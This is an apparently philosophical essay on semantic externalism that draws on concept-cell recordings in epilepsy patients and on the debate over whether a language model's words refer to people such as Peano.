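Pietroski explains some inferences in the same way. Anyone who understands "A girl who sang won a big prize" can tell that a girl won a prize. On his view, "who sang" and "big" are instructions to add concepts, and if we leave those concepts out, we get a simpler thought that the original already contained. He compares finding this inference obvious to hearing that two words rhyme, which depends on how we represent their sounds.

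Lumen Learning cites a 1963 paper by Jerrold Katz and Fodor for another reason to keep the outside world out of a theory of meaning. Suppose a family wonders whether to take junior back to the zoo, or whether to take the lion back. We know that the child would look at the animals and the lion would go into a cage, but only because we know about zoos. Almost any fact could help somebody interpret some sentence, so no theory could list all such facts in advance. This is a good reason to separate what words mean from what speakers know about the world, but it is not an argument against external reference, because Kripke and Putnam also separated the two in their cases of Feynman and the elms.

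### Truth, error and disagreement

Burge's patient and his doctor disagree about whether he has arthritis in his thigh. Suppose the meaning of "arthritis" is an instruction for finding a concept in one's own mind. An instruction is neither true nor false, so their disagreement must depend on the concepts they find. The doctor contradicts the patient only if both concepts apply to the same disease, and we still need to explain why they do.

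Chomsky thought that people can communicate without sharing a meaning. A hearer may begin by assuming that the speaker is just like himself, and then correct for differences as he notices them. This is a plausible account of how the doctor works out what the patient has in mind, but it doesn't settle which of them is right about whether arthritis can occur in the thigh.

Pietroski's theory leaves room for an answer because he accepts externalism about many concepts. He grants that people can use "water" to express a concept that applies only to H₂O, even if they have never heard of hydrogen. He thinks Putnam's story shows something about such concepts but not about the meaning of the word. He rejects the assumption, which Putnam kept, that meaning determines extension, and holds that knowing a meaning is a matter of one's internal state.

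To some extent, then, internalists and externalists are using "meaning" for different things. Lumen Learning goes further and concludes that they are asking different questions. That is largely true of Kripke and Chomsky, since we cannot learn from a grammar of English whom a student is talking about when he says "Gödel". But Burge and Fodor disagreed about whether psychologists should classify the twins' thoughts as the same. Pietroski's dispute with Davidson and Lewis is also about more than the word "meaning". If he is right, linguists who assign truth conditions to sentences are describing something sentences do not have.

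In *What Externalism Is Not (Necessarily)*, Sakai suggests that linguists have neglected externalism because it relies on truth and extension, which lie outside the faculty of language, but argues that this does not make externalism irrelevant to linguistics. Some linguists, such as Ronald Langacker, think that grammar reflects how people perceive the world and act on it, so they count the relation between meaning and the environment as part of their subject. Even if Chomsky is right to leave that relation out of his own science, others might still be able to study it.

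Pietroski's theory also leaves open how each of the two women refers to her own dentist. The name "Weber" leads each woman to a concept, and the two concepts are exactly alike as brain states. If people refer by expressing concepts, something has to make each woman's concept a concept of her own dentist. The instruction for finding the concept cannot do this, because it is the same in both women.

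## How a brain state can be about a particular person

Each of the two women can think of her dentist when she sees him in the street, hears his voice on the telephone or reads his name on a bill. If she uses the same concept each time, the same brain state should become active. Neuroscientists have recorded cells that behave roughly this way.

### Cells that respond to a face and a name

When drugs fail to control a person's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes in her brain for a week or so to find out where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips also pick up the firing of individual neurons. Many of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, an area on the inner side of each half of the brain. This area includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories.

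In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients. They first showed each patient about ninety pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. If a picture made a neuron fire, they later showed several different pictures of the same person or thing. They recorded 993 "units", each either one neuron or a few neighbouring neurons whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to the same person or thing in quite different pictures.

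One neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but hardly responded to the other eighty pictures, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry". Only eight units in the study responded to both pictures of a person and that person's name.

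Later studies found more of them. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from 17 patients and found 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and Niediek and colleagues call those units concept cells. A neuron can respond to a spoken name too. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 report of a neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her name, both written and spoken.

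The cells' response to names matters because the letters "Halle Berry" look nothing like the woman. According to *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, which draws on recordings from 3,173 neurons, cells in this area respond to regions in a space of visual features, so a cell would fire at anything that looked similar enough. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject a similar account of how these cells respond to faces, objecting that the study behind it showed each picture only once and that the cells responded too late to be part of seeing. Most of the cells respond only to pictures, and the visual account may still be right about many of these, but it cannot explain the response to a name.

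In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024) had 22 patients read pairs of sentences such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant. He ordered a drink." A cell that had fired at "Shrek" fired again at "he". According to ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds*, it did not fire at "he" when Shrek was missing from the first sentence. Dolan (2024), in *Concept cells and pronouns*, adds that when the cell had responded strongly to the pronoun, patients were more likely to answer correctly whom it referred to. So "he" may or may not activate the cell, depending on whom the reader takes it to refer to.

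The cells also seem to keep responding to the same person when the patient's thoughts about that person change. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn two different stories about the same person or place. Of the 33 units that responded to one person or place more than another, only one responded differently to the two stories. Using all the recorded units together, a computer program identified the person or place in a story 84% of the time, but did hardly better than chance at identifying which story it was. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) likewise found largely separate neurons for pictures and for the questions patients had to answer about them. One would expect these results if the cells contributed to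 a thought roughly what a name contributes to a sentence.

A thought about Aniston involves more than a single cell, however. Quian Quiroga told Quanta Magazine in *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025) that if there were only one neuron for each concept, his chance of finding it would have been close to zero. Some cells also respond to more than one person. The hippocampus may not be necessary for such thoughts. The patient known as H.M. could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobes on both sides, but according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. Niediek and colleagues also found concept cells active during deep sleep, when a patient may not have been thinking of anyone.

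### People who lose names

Evidence about where the brain handles proper names also comes from people who can no longer retrieve them. Semenza (1989), in *Evidence From Aphasia For the Role of Proper Names*, described a patient who lost this ability after brain damage. Semenza took the case to support the view that names are "pure referring expressions", which is close to Mill's view.

Many later patients could not name a familiar face but could still say, for example, what the person did for a living. *Neurophysiological evidence for crossmodal (face-name) person-identity representation* states that there are no known descriptions of the opposite pattern, in which someone can name a face but can no longer recall anything else about the person. Psychologists have concluded that people normally retrieve a person's name through what they know about that person.

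This conclusion concerns how a speaker finds a name, not what the name refers to, so it gives descriptivists little support. Similarly, a man may find a friend's telephone number by looking up her street, but the number reaches her because of how engineers connected the line. Semenza's inference is open to a similar objection, because a brain could store proper names separately from common nouns even if each name were tied to a description.

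Antonio Damasio's group traced the loss of names to damage in and around the left temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. Burkhardt, Duffau and Herbet (2025), in *Networks for proper versus common name retrieval*, broadly agree, concluding that the front of the temporal lobe is more specifically involved in retrieving proper names, and areas further back in retrieving common nouns. But on a rival theory, the front parts of both temporal lobes combine all kinds of knowledge and have no special role in naming individuals. Rice, Caswell and colleagues (2018), in *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Semantic Memory*, tested 40 patients after surgery on the left or right temporal lobe and found that both groups had trouble naming and recognising famous faces.

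Semenza (2011), in *Naming with Proper Names*, concludes that group studies link proper names to the left temporal pole, whereas studies of individual patients suggest a larger network. *How Are 'Barack Obama' and 'President Elect' Differentially Stored in the Brain?* lists a case in which damage to the left thalamus, deep in the brain, impaired a patient's processing of people's names.

*Concept cells in the temporal pole and the posterior cingulate cortex* (Dornier, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) connects these findings with the recordings. It reports cells in the temporal pole that behaved like concept cells and responded sooner than cells in the hippocampus. The vehicle of a thought about a particular person may therefore span both areas.

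The way a neuron fires does not explain why it is about a particular person. Suppose a patient has a neuron in the hippocampus that fires at pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and the patient has an exact duplicate on a distant planet with its own Jennifer Aniston. The duplicate's matching neuron fires at pictures of that other woman. If someone secretly swapped the two sets of photographs, the recordings from both neurons would look the same as before. Researchers call the patient's neuron an Aniston cell because they know whose pictures they showed the patient.

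### Information and the Sydney Opera House

In 1981 Fred Dretske tried to explain content by means of information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver of the signal already knows about s. The firing of the Aniston neuron would therefore have to make it certain that Aniston was in view. In the laboratory it came close, because somebody who saw only the recording could have picked out the seven pictures of her alone. Everyday life is less tidy. Suppose that the neuron fires at 95% of glimpses of Aniston and 1% of glimpses of other people, and that one glimpse in ten thousand is of her. Then:

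P(Aniston | firing) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

More than 99 in every 100 bursts of firing would be false alarms. Relaxing the definition, so that a signal carries information about whatever it makes more likely, would not explain why the neuron stands for Aniston in particular. The firing makes it about ninety times more likely that Aniston is in view, but it also makes it more likely that a woman is in view and that a certain pattern of light is falling on the retina.

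Dretske's theory does give an externalist answer about the duplicate, because what a signal indicates depends on what is around to cause it. The patient's neuron can carry information about our Aniston without ruling out the woman on the distant planet, since he never comes across her. The duplicate's neuron carries information about that other woman. If both women lived in the patient's town and looked exactly alike, the firing would indicate only that one or the other was there.

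The theory has more trouble with mistakes, and the 2005 experiment includes one. A patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for pictures of the Sydney Opera House. A unit in the patient's hippocampus fired in response to pictures of both buildings and to the written words "Sydney Opera". If a brain state represents whatever causes it, this one represented "the Opera House or the temple", so it was correct even when the patient was wrong about the temple. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because adding "or" to the content makes every mistake count as correct.

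Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted the two buildings as one in their analysis because the patient did. That was sensible, but it relied on what the patient took the pictures to show, which a theory of content has to explain.

Dretske suggested that a state gets its content while a person is learning to use it, when teachers correct her errors, and that it can be false afterwards. If the patient learned from pictures of the Opera House, the unit would stand for that building alone. Fodor objected that the temple would have triggered the same response during the lessons if anyone had shown it. So even then, the state indicated that one of the two buildings was there, although the only one ever shown was the Opera House.

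Fodor's own proposal, from 1987, was that false responses depend on true ones but not the other way round. He called this asymmetric dependence. The unit stands for the Opera House and not the temple if:

- the temple would not make the unit fire if the Opera House did not; and
- the Opera House would make it fire even if the temple did not.

Both conditions plausibly hold here. If the patient learned to tell the buildings apart, the unit would presumably stop responding to the temple and keep responding to the Opera House.

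The proposal also accounts for some responses that are not mistakes. Arruda and Quian Quiroga mention a neuron that responded to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in the series *Friends*, but not to others in the cast. The patient need not have confused the two women. Perhaps a picture of Kudrow brought Aniston to mind, so that the response to Kudrow depended on the response to Aniston. But researchers have made neurons respond to a new picture by pairing it with one they already responded to, and in about half of these cases the new response was as fast as the old one. If the neuron now responds directly to the second person, rather than by way of the first, the asymmetry may be gone, and it is unclear which person the neuron stands for.

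A perfect double of Aniston is a harder case. Both women would make the neuron fire because of their shared looks, so neither response would depend on the other. We could find an asymmetry in the patient's past. If Aniston had looked different, the neuron would now respond to a different face, whereas the double's appearance had no effect on how the neuron developed. But Fodor meant the dependence to hold at a given time, not over a person's history. At one stage he also required that the thing represented must actually have caused some of the responses. This rules out a double whom the patient has never encountered, but it does so by relying on the patient's history.

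Critics also ask why the response to the temple should depend on the response to the Opera House. The obvious explanation is that the patient mistakes the temple for the Opera House, but that explanation already assumes that the state is about the Opera House.

### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantics starts instead from a brain state's function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, and a heart that stops pumping still has that function. If brain states have functions in this sense, they can fail to perform them, which makes misrepresentation possible.

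The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies and also at small pellets an experimenter throws past it. The same kind of signal in its visual system triggers the snap in both cases. Ruth Millikan argued that the signal's content depends on how the frog uses it. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her account the signal represents food and misrepresents the pellet. Karen Neander looked at what the detecting cells were selected to respond to, and would say that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. On this view the signal represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

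Neander's answer, that the frog's brain state represents something small, dark and moving, fits better with how neuroscientists explain a frog's vision, which is by the features its cells can detect. Millikan's answer, that the state represents food, better explains why the frog snaps at all. Fodor thought that natural selection could not decide between them, because nearly everything small, dark and moving in a frog's pond was food, so frogs that hunted either one would have caught the other.

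Evolution cannot have given anyone a cell for Jennifer Aniston, but Millikan uses the example of a chameleon to explain how a new state can have a function. The mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching it to whatever the animal is sitting on. When a chameleon sits on a branch, its colour has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour before. Similarly, the brain may have a mechanism for keeping track of individuals. If that mechanism sets up a group of cells in response to Aniston, those cells have the function of keeping track of her.

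Learning, like evolution, may help determine what a brain state is about. In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from evolution, from learning, and from what has helped an animal to survive. He asks which relation between an inner state and the world explains the animal's success. For example, a child might get a smile when she recognises her aunt and greets her by name, but a puzzled look when she greets a stranger by that name. She keeps the response that works, and it works because it occurs when her aunt is present.

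These theories explain the patient's mistake well. A cell that keeps track of a building lets the patient store facts about it and use them when he sees it again. If he sees the temple and says it is in Sydney, he is wrongly applying facts he stored about one building to another.

They also face a version of Fodor's worry about the frog. Someone who knows Aniston only from *Friends* might never have had to distinguish the actress from Rachel, the character she plays, so success would not settle which of them the cell is for. Recordings can sometimes help. The Halle Berry cell responded to her as Catwoman and out of costume, but not to other Catwomen, so it tracked the actress and not the role. It also responded to her written name, so it could not have been tracking a particular look, which is what Neander's treatment of the frog might suggest.

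Shrek is a problem for all these theories because there is no ogre for a cell to carry information about or track. One could say that the cell tracks the films and pictures, or a fictional character, which Kripke takes to be an abstract object that storytellers create. But a patient who reads "He ordered a drink" may be pretending that there is someone in the restaurant to think of, and she is probably not thinking of an abstract object.

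### Someone known only by name

Most people whose brains respond to Jennifer Aniston have never met her. Light from her face reached a camera, and the pictures reached them. The student who heard a lecture about Teska Holm, the woman from the fishing village, had not even seen a picture. Yet the recordings suggest how his brain could come to have a state that is about her:

1. The historian says "Teska Holm", and some cells in the student's brain begin to respond to the sound.
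2. The lecture links these cells with others that already respond to ships, sailors and drowning.
3. When he next hears or reads the name, the same cells become active and bring back what he associates with it.
4. If he ever sees a portrait with her name under it, the cells may start to respond to her face too.

The second and fourth steps resemble the experiments in which neurons quickly began responding to a new picture after researchers had paired it with a familiar one. But those experiments used things that patients could see, and that a name and a few remarks have the same effect is a conjecture. Researchers also usually look for concept cells by showing pictures first, which would miss a cell for someone the patient knows only by name. They could test the conjecture by telling patients about a stranger and then recording how their neurons respond to the stranger's name.

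If the conjecture is right, only the name links the student's cells to Teska, and it reached him through a chain of speakers. His cells would store the false belief that she drowned two sailors just as they would a true one. This is a possible physical basis for reference borrowing. A reader's response to "he" is similar on a small scale, since the pronoun activates the Shrek cell only because of an earlier name.

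Theories of content still have to explain why the chain matters. On Dretske's theory, a false story carries no information that Teska was brutal, but the historian's use of her name may carry information about whom he is discussing. Millikan answered more directly that hearing about someone is a way of perceiving that person, much as one can see someone on television. People go on using a name because speakers and hearers benefit from using it to keep track of the same individual. A cell that responds to the name would therefore have the function of collecting what others say about the name's bearer, even if they are often wrong.

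### A replica with the same neurons

The replica of Davidson that lightning produced in a swamp seems to pose a problem for the view that content depends on history. Suppose the lightning had copied the patient instead. The replica's neuron fires at pictures of Aniston and at her name, and when researchers ask who is on the screen, the replica says "Jennifer Aniston". But the replica has no past, so nothing selected its neuron for any purpose, and no lesson or film shaped it. Teleosemantics seems to imply that the neuron is about nobody and that the replica has no thoughts at all, which many philosophers find incredible.

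Neander replied with a "swampcow", an animal exactly like a cow that also came together by accident. Biologists classify animals by descent, so the swampcow is not a cow. On Neander's view, functions also depend on history, so we should not expect an accidental replica to have them. Dretske gave the example of a car that lightning assembles in a junkyard. If the pointer on its dashboard does not move when the tank is filled, we cannot say that the fuel gauge is broken, because nothing gave the pointer the function of showing the fuel level.

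These comparisons make it easier to accept that the neuron has no function, but they do less to show that thinking requires functions, which the critics deny. David Papineau instead answered the critics by proposing that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs turn out to be in our world, much as chemistry tells us what water turned out to be. Intuitions about imaginary creatures would then be weak evidence against teleosemantics, just as first impressions of a strange liquid would be weak evidence against chemistry. This reply raises a problem for externalists, though, because they rely on intuitions about Twin Earth, which is also imaginary.

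The result is less drastic on Shea's theory, because a replica would lack contents for only a short time. Functions can come from learning and from helping an animal survive, so the replica can begin to acquire them as soon as its actions have results.

Fodor thought it obvious that such a replica would have thoughts, and a theory like his can allow this if it requires no history. The replica's concept of a horse would be about horses if horses would reliably activate it and other things would activate it only because horses do. But such a theory gives no reason to say that the replica's Aniston neuron is about our Aniston rather than the woman on the distant planet, because the replica came about by chance and fits both women equally well.

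So the example is awkward for a historical theory of all thought, since it is hard to believe that the replica cannot think that something is red. It is much less awkward for a historical theory of thoughts about particular people, such as Aniston or Davidson's friends.

### One woman, two vehicles

An externalist can therefore accept all the recordings. As in Davidson's comparison with sunburn, the vehicle is in the patient's head, but it is about Aniston because of his encounters with her pictures and her name. The recordings do not refute internalism, because a defender of narrow content can say that the patient's cells and the duplicate's also share a content. But finding a specific brain state for a specific person gives internalism no special support, although it may seem to.

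The division between vehicle and content also suggests an answer to Frege's puzzle. Suppose a man has read about Norma Jeane Baker, a factory worker, and has seen Marilyn Monroe's films, but does not know that they were the same woman. He may have two groups of cells, one for each name. Both groups are about the same woman, so learning that Norma Jeane is Marilyn gives him no new person to think about. But it links the two groups, so he can use what he knew under one name when he thinks of her under the other. A follower of Mill can therefore explain the discovery as a change in the vehicles, without appealing to descriptions.

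This answer is attractive but incomplete. It explains what happens in one man's head when he makes the discovery, but not what he has in common with someone else who has made it, since their brains may store the two names quite differently.

Egan would treat the content of the Aniston cell as she treated content in Marr's theory of vision, as a gloss on the science rather than part of it. We choose the gloss to suit our purposes. A neuroscientist could describe the cell's inputs, its firing and its effects on other cells without mentioning Aniston, and the description would be equally true of the duplicate. The researchers' decision to count the temple and the Opera House as one landmark also fits Egan's view, because they made it to suit their analysis.

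Even if the content is a gloss, it is not arbitrary, because the patient's history makes it wrong to label the cell with the name of the woman on the distant planet. Egan can accept this. She disagrees with Millikan and Shea about whether the relation to Aniston itself explains anything. It probably does not explain why the cell fires, but it does help explain why the patient can answer questions about Aniston correctly, as we would expect given the value of wide content in explaining success.

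Others doubt that neuroscientists mean anything definite by "representation". Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, notes that the word is used throughout the field without a widely accepted view of what makes neural activity a representation. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short descriptions of how a brain responded to something and asked whether various terms applied. The neuroscientists and psychologists were generally unsure whether to call the activity a representation. Favela and Machery concluded that scientists should either reform the concept or give it up.

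Richmond (2023), in a commentary on their paper, objects that this conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. Hesitation over short descriptions is weak grounds for abandoning the concept, since scientists may need to know more about what a cell does before they can say whether it represents anything. But the survey is a good reason not to treat the phrase "represents Jennifer Aniston" in a scientific paper as a finding about content. We can often replace "represents" with "responds selectively to" without losing anything. That replacement does not work for the patient who looked at the temple. His cells responded to the temple just as they did to the Opera House, and to say that he made a mistake, we have to say which building he took the temple to be.

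## Whether a language model's words refer

In 1981 Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happened to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant had never seen Churchill and had no intention of drawing anyone, so Putnam denied that the line depicted him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) adapts the story. Ants at a picnic leave a trail that looks like the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a student of logic, sends you a message with the same words. The trail is not about anyone, but Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem.

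A language model could produce this sentence too. Such a model is a program that developers train on an enormous collection of writing to predict what comes next from the text so far. They then usually adjust it with sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. When it outputs "Peano", the word may refer to Peano, as it does in Luke's message, or it may only look like his name, as it does in the sand.

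### Strings with a history

Many people first think the model is like the ants, because it has only had contact with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that an octopus that learned English by eavesdropping on people on land might say the right things about coconuts without knowing what "coconut" means. Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and finds only more Chinese. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a model produces patterns and that its human readers connect the word "Paris" with the city.

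Mandelkern and Linzen answer with an argument from Kripke and Putnam:

1. Luke has never met Peano, cannot tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is false. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano.
2. So a word can refer even if its user has no experience or accurate knowledge of the thing. What matters is the word's history, which connects a community's use of it to the thing.
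3. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
4. So a model's lack of contact with anything but text does not prevent its words from referring.

This argument removes an obstacle but doesn't show that a model's words refer. The model would also have to belong to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots' fluency counts in favour of their belonging, but leave the question open. The argument is also compatible with Bender and Koller's view of understanding. Their octopus might refer to coconuts while knowing only what people say about them. It could also meet Putnam's requirement that speakers know a stereotype, since it could easily learn that coconuts are brown and grow on palm trees.

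Mandelkern and Linzen support their conclusion with the story of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves. If he learns to use it well and writes that Peano proved the theorem, most of us would say that he is referring to Peano. The example makes it hard to insist that reference requires sensory contact. It is less helpful for deciding whether machines refer, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out of the chamber and presumably means something by his messages.

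### Training in place of an intention

Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention must be very slight, since small children use names without any idea of a language community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an intention. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that it could.

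Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions but argues that their words refer anyway. In Koch's view, Kripke required an intention only to ensure that people who borrow a name keep using it as before, since they are free to use it differently. A model lacks that freedom because its developers train it until it uses words as the writers of its training text did, so training serves the same purpose as the intention. Koch extends the argument from names to words such as "water", "gold" and "money", which speakers also pass on to one another.

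In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Mitchell Green replies that this strategy is needlessly controversial. Green argues that models and people process words very differently, and that a model that cannot see a red ball or make an apology does not use words exactly as we do. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that the claim is about what developers built models to do, not how models do it. Koch adds that a person who could not apologise could still use names.

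Green proposes that words keep their meaning whenever someone produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. If a visitor repeats a Swahili sentence about dogs without understanding it, her words are still about dogs. Koch objects that the visitor must at least intend to produce a Swahili sentence. An English speaker whose cough sounds like "go" has not used the word "go".

Koch's account works well for names common in the training text, but less well for names a model makes up. Chatbots sometimes cite articles that do not exist. Suppose one attributes such an article to "George Smith". The training text probably mentions several people called George Smith, but it would be odd to say that the chatbot has made a false claim about any of them. Using a name as other people have used it does not settle which of its bearers one is talking about. The case of Kripke's teacher, who gave his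 class the first name that came into his head, raises the same difficulty.

### Theories made for people

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank refuses her a mortgage, and she asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. Nobody can find the answer in the program's millions of calculations. Cappelen and Dever look for it in the program's history, including its training on old cases that human assessors had scored.

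Cappelen and Dever think that existing externalist theories mix general conditions on reference with accidental features of human communication, which we should remove. For names, they adapt Evans's idea of a dominant source. On their version, a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant source of a set of information the system received in training. A model's "Peano" would then refer to Peano because most of what people have written under that name traces back to him.

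It is hard to decide which features are accidental. If we drop the intention only because machines lack it, we have assumed that their words refer. Koch handles this better by explaining what the intention is for and then looking for something else that does the same job.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that everything has causes, but an effect does not represent something merely because that thing caused it. They also note that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a name refers to the dominant source of what a model has stored under it, and that source is a famous boxer, then the model is talking about the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

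The effect of the surrounding text weakens this second objection. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a typical model starts with the same list of numbers for a word wherever it occurs, then repeatedly changes the list based on the other words. "Paris" in a sentence about the Louvre therefore leads to a different state from "Paris" in a sentence about Texas. Cappelen and Dever could look for the dominant source of the state behind a particular use of the name, rather than the dominant source of everything stored under it.

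### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is short:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions and beliefs.
3. So what they produce is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think Sita has said something false, because she was talking about an animal. If a model produced the same sentence, nothing would settle which kind of bat it was about. They extend the point to words that are not ambiguous in English, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something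 has to connect the speaker's use of it to one of them.

The intentions they require can be implicit. Sita needs only an inner representation that corresponds to the animal and leads her to say what she does. They argue that a model lacks even this, because it works on numbered fragments of text that are often not meaningful units, and the same kind of program can process proteins or brain scans. If someone asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita remembers which train goes there, while a model calculates which fragments are likely to follow the question.

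In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea replies that a description of firing neurons would not mention intentions either, although people have them. So a description of a model's parts cannot show that the model has no intentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment on what such parts do in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that an internal feature associated with Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

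A state that corresponds to Texas and guides the answer is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit attitude. They could reply that the state corresponds only to the word "Texas" and the words that occur near it. But then the disagreement is about what the state represents, and showing that the model works on numbered fragments does not settle it.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, whose copies are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves a text that somebody wrote, whereas a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. If people had written the same training text in a language whose words meant something else, the model would have had the same parameters and outputs. An externalist can accept this as a version of Twin Earth, in which the model's words would refer to different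 things because they had a different history.

### What the training rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a model's internal states, rather than its words, could be about the world. According to Rhee, they set two conditions. The states must carry information about things through causal relations, which may run through text, and the states must have acquired the function of carrying that information through training. The second condition comes from teleosemantics. A model could meet the first condition by inheriting the history of the name "Peano" and still fail the second.

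Training a model only to predict text rewards it as much for repeating a popular error as for repeating a truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore give most weight to the later stage, in which people rate the model's answers. If the raters prefer correct answers, training can favour states that track the facts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that some models can meet the conditions in limited domains without such ratings.

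Raters often cannot check an answer and may reward whatever sounds right, so some of a model's internal states may have the function of tracking what raters believe. This is a serious worry about those states, but it matters less for the model's words, since Luke's word "Peano" can refer to Peano even if nobody has rewarded Luke for being right about him.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* also asks why reference matters if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference makes mistakes possible. If a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, its sentence saying that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic is false and someone can correct it, whereas a trail left by ants that happens to spell out the same sentence is neither true nor false.

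### Telling Paris from Paris

Rhee accepts that models inherit reference from human language but argues that a chain of uses alone does not explain how a model uses "Paris" for the French capital in one sentence and for a town in Texas in the next. To explain this, Rhee appeals to referential profiles, the patterns of descriptions, contrasts, corrections and inferences that keep speakers on the same topic.

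In a model, a profile has to take the form of numbers. After processing the text so far, the model is in a state h, which is a list of numbers. Each possible next word v has its own list e and a constant b, and its score is:

z(v) = ⟨h, e(v)⟩ + b(v)

The term in angle brackets, the inner product, is large when the two lists point in a similar direction. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

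p(v | h) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over every word u in the vocabulary

After "Paris is the capital of", a language model should give "France" a high score. During training, each example raises the score of the word that came next in the text and lowers the scores of all the others. Every passage about Paris therefore changes the relative scores of "France", "Louvre", "Texas" and thousands of other words.

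Rhee's best evidence that such profiles exist is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in another model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The model receives the bridge's name in several pieces, so it must have learned to treat them as a unit.

Profiles explain how a model uses a name competently, but they cannot make the name refer. The student who thinks Teska Holm was a brutal sea captain is still talking about her, even though his profile is wrong in every detail. A model trained on Twin Earth could also have the same numbers as one trained here. Rhee agrees that reference comes from human practice, so the profile adds to the chain rather than replacing it.

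### The words and the machine

Most of these arguments concern whether a model's words refer. Whether the model itself refers to anyone is a separate question. When a person mistakes Smith for Jones and calls him "Jones", the name refers to Jones, but the speaker has Smith in mind and in that sense refers to Smith. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside the question of whether models refer in this sense. Koch is inclined to think that a model always refers to whatever its words refer to, but does not argue for this.

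The names in an encyclopedia refer to people although the book has nobody in mind. The people who wrote it did, however, whereas a chatbot may produce a sentence about Peano that no human has ever written. The model's words could still refer even if it has nobody in mind, and this seems the safer view for now. Experiments like the one on Texas might change that view. If researchers found that a state associated with Dedekind had led a model to output "Peano", they would have some reason to distinguish the person the model had in mind from the person its word named.

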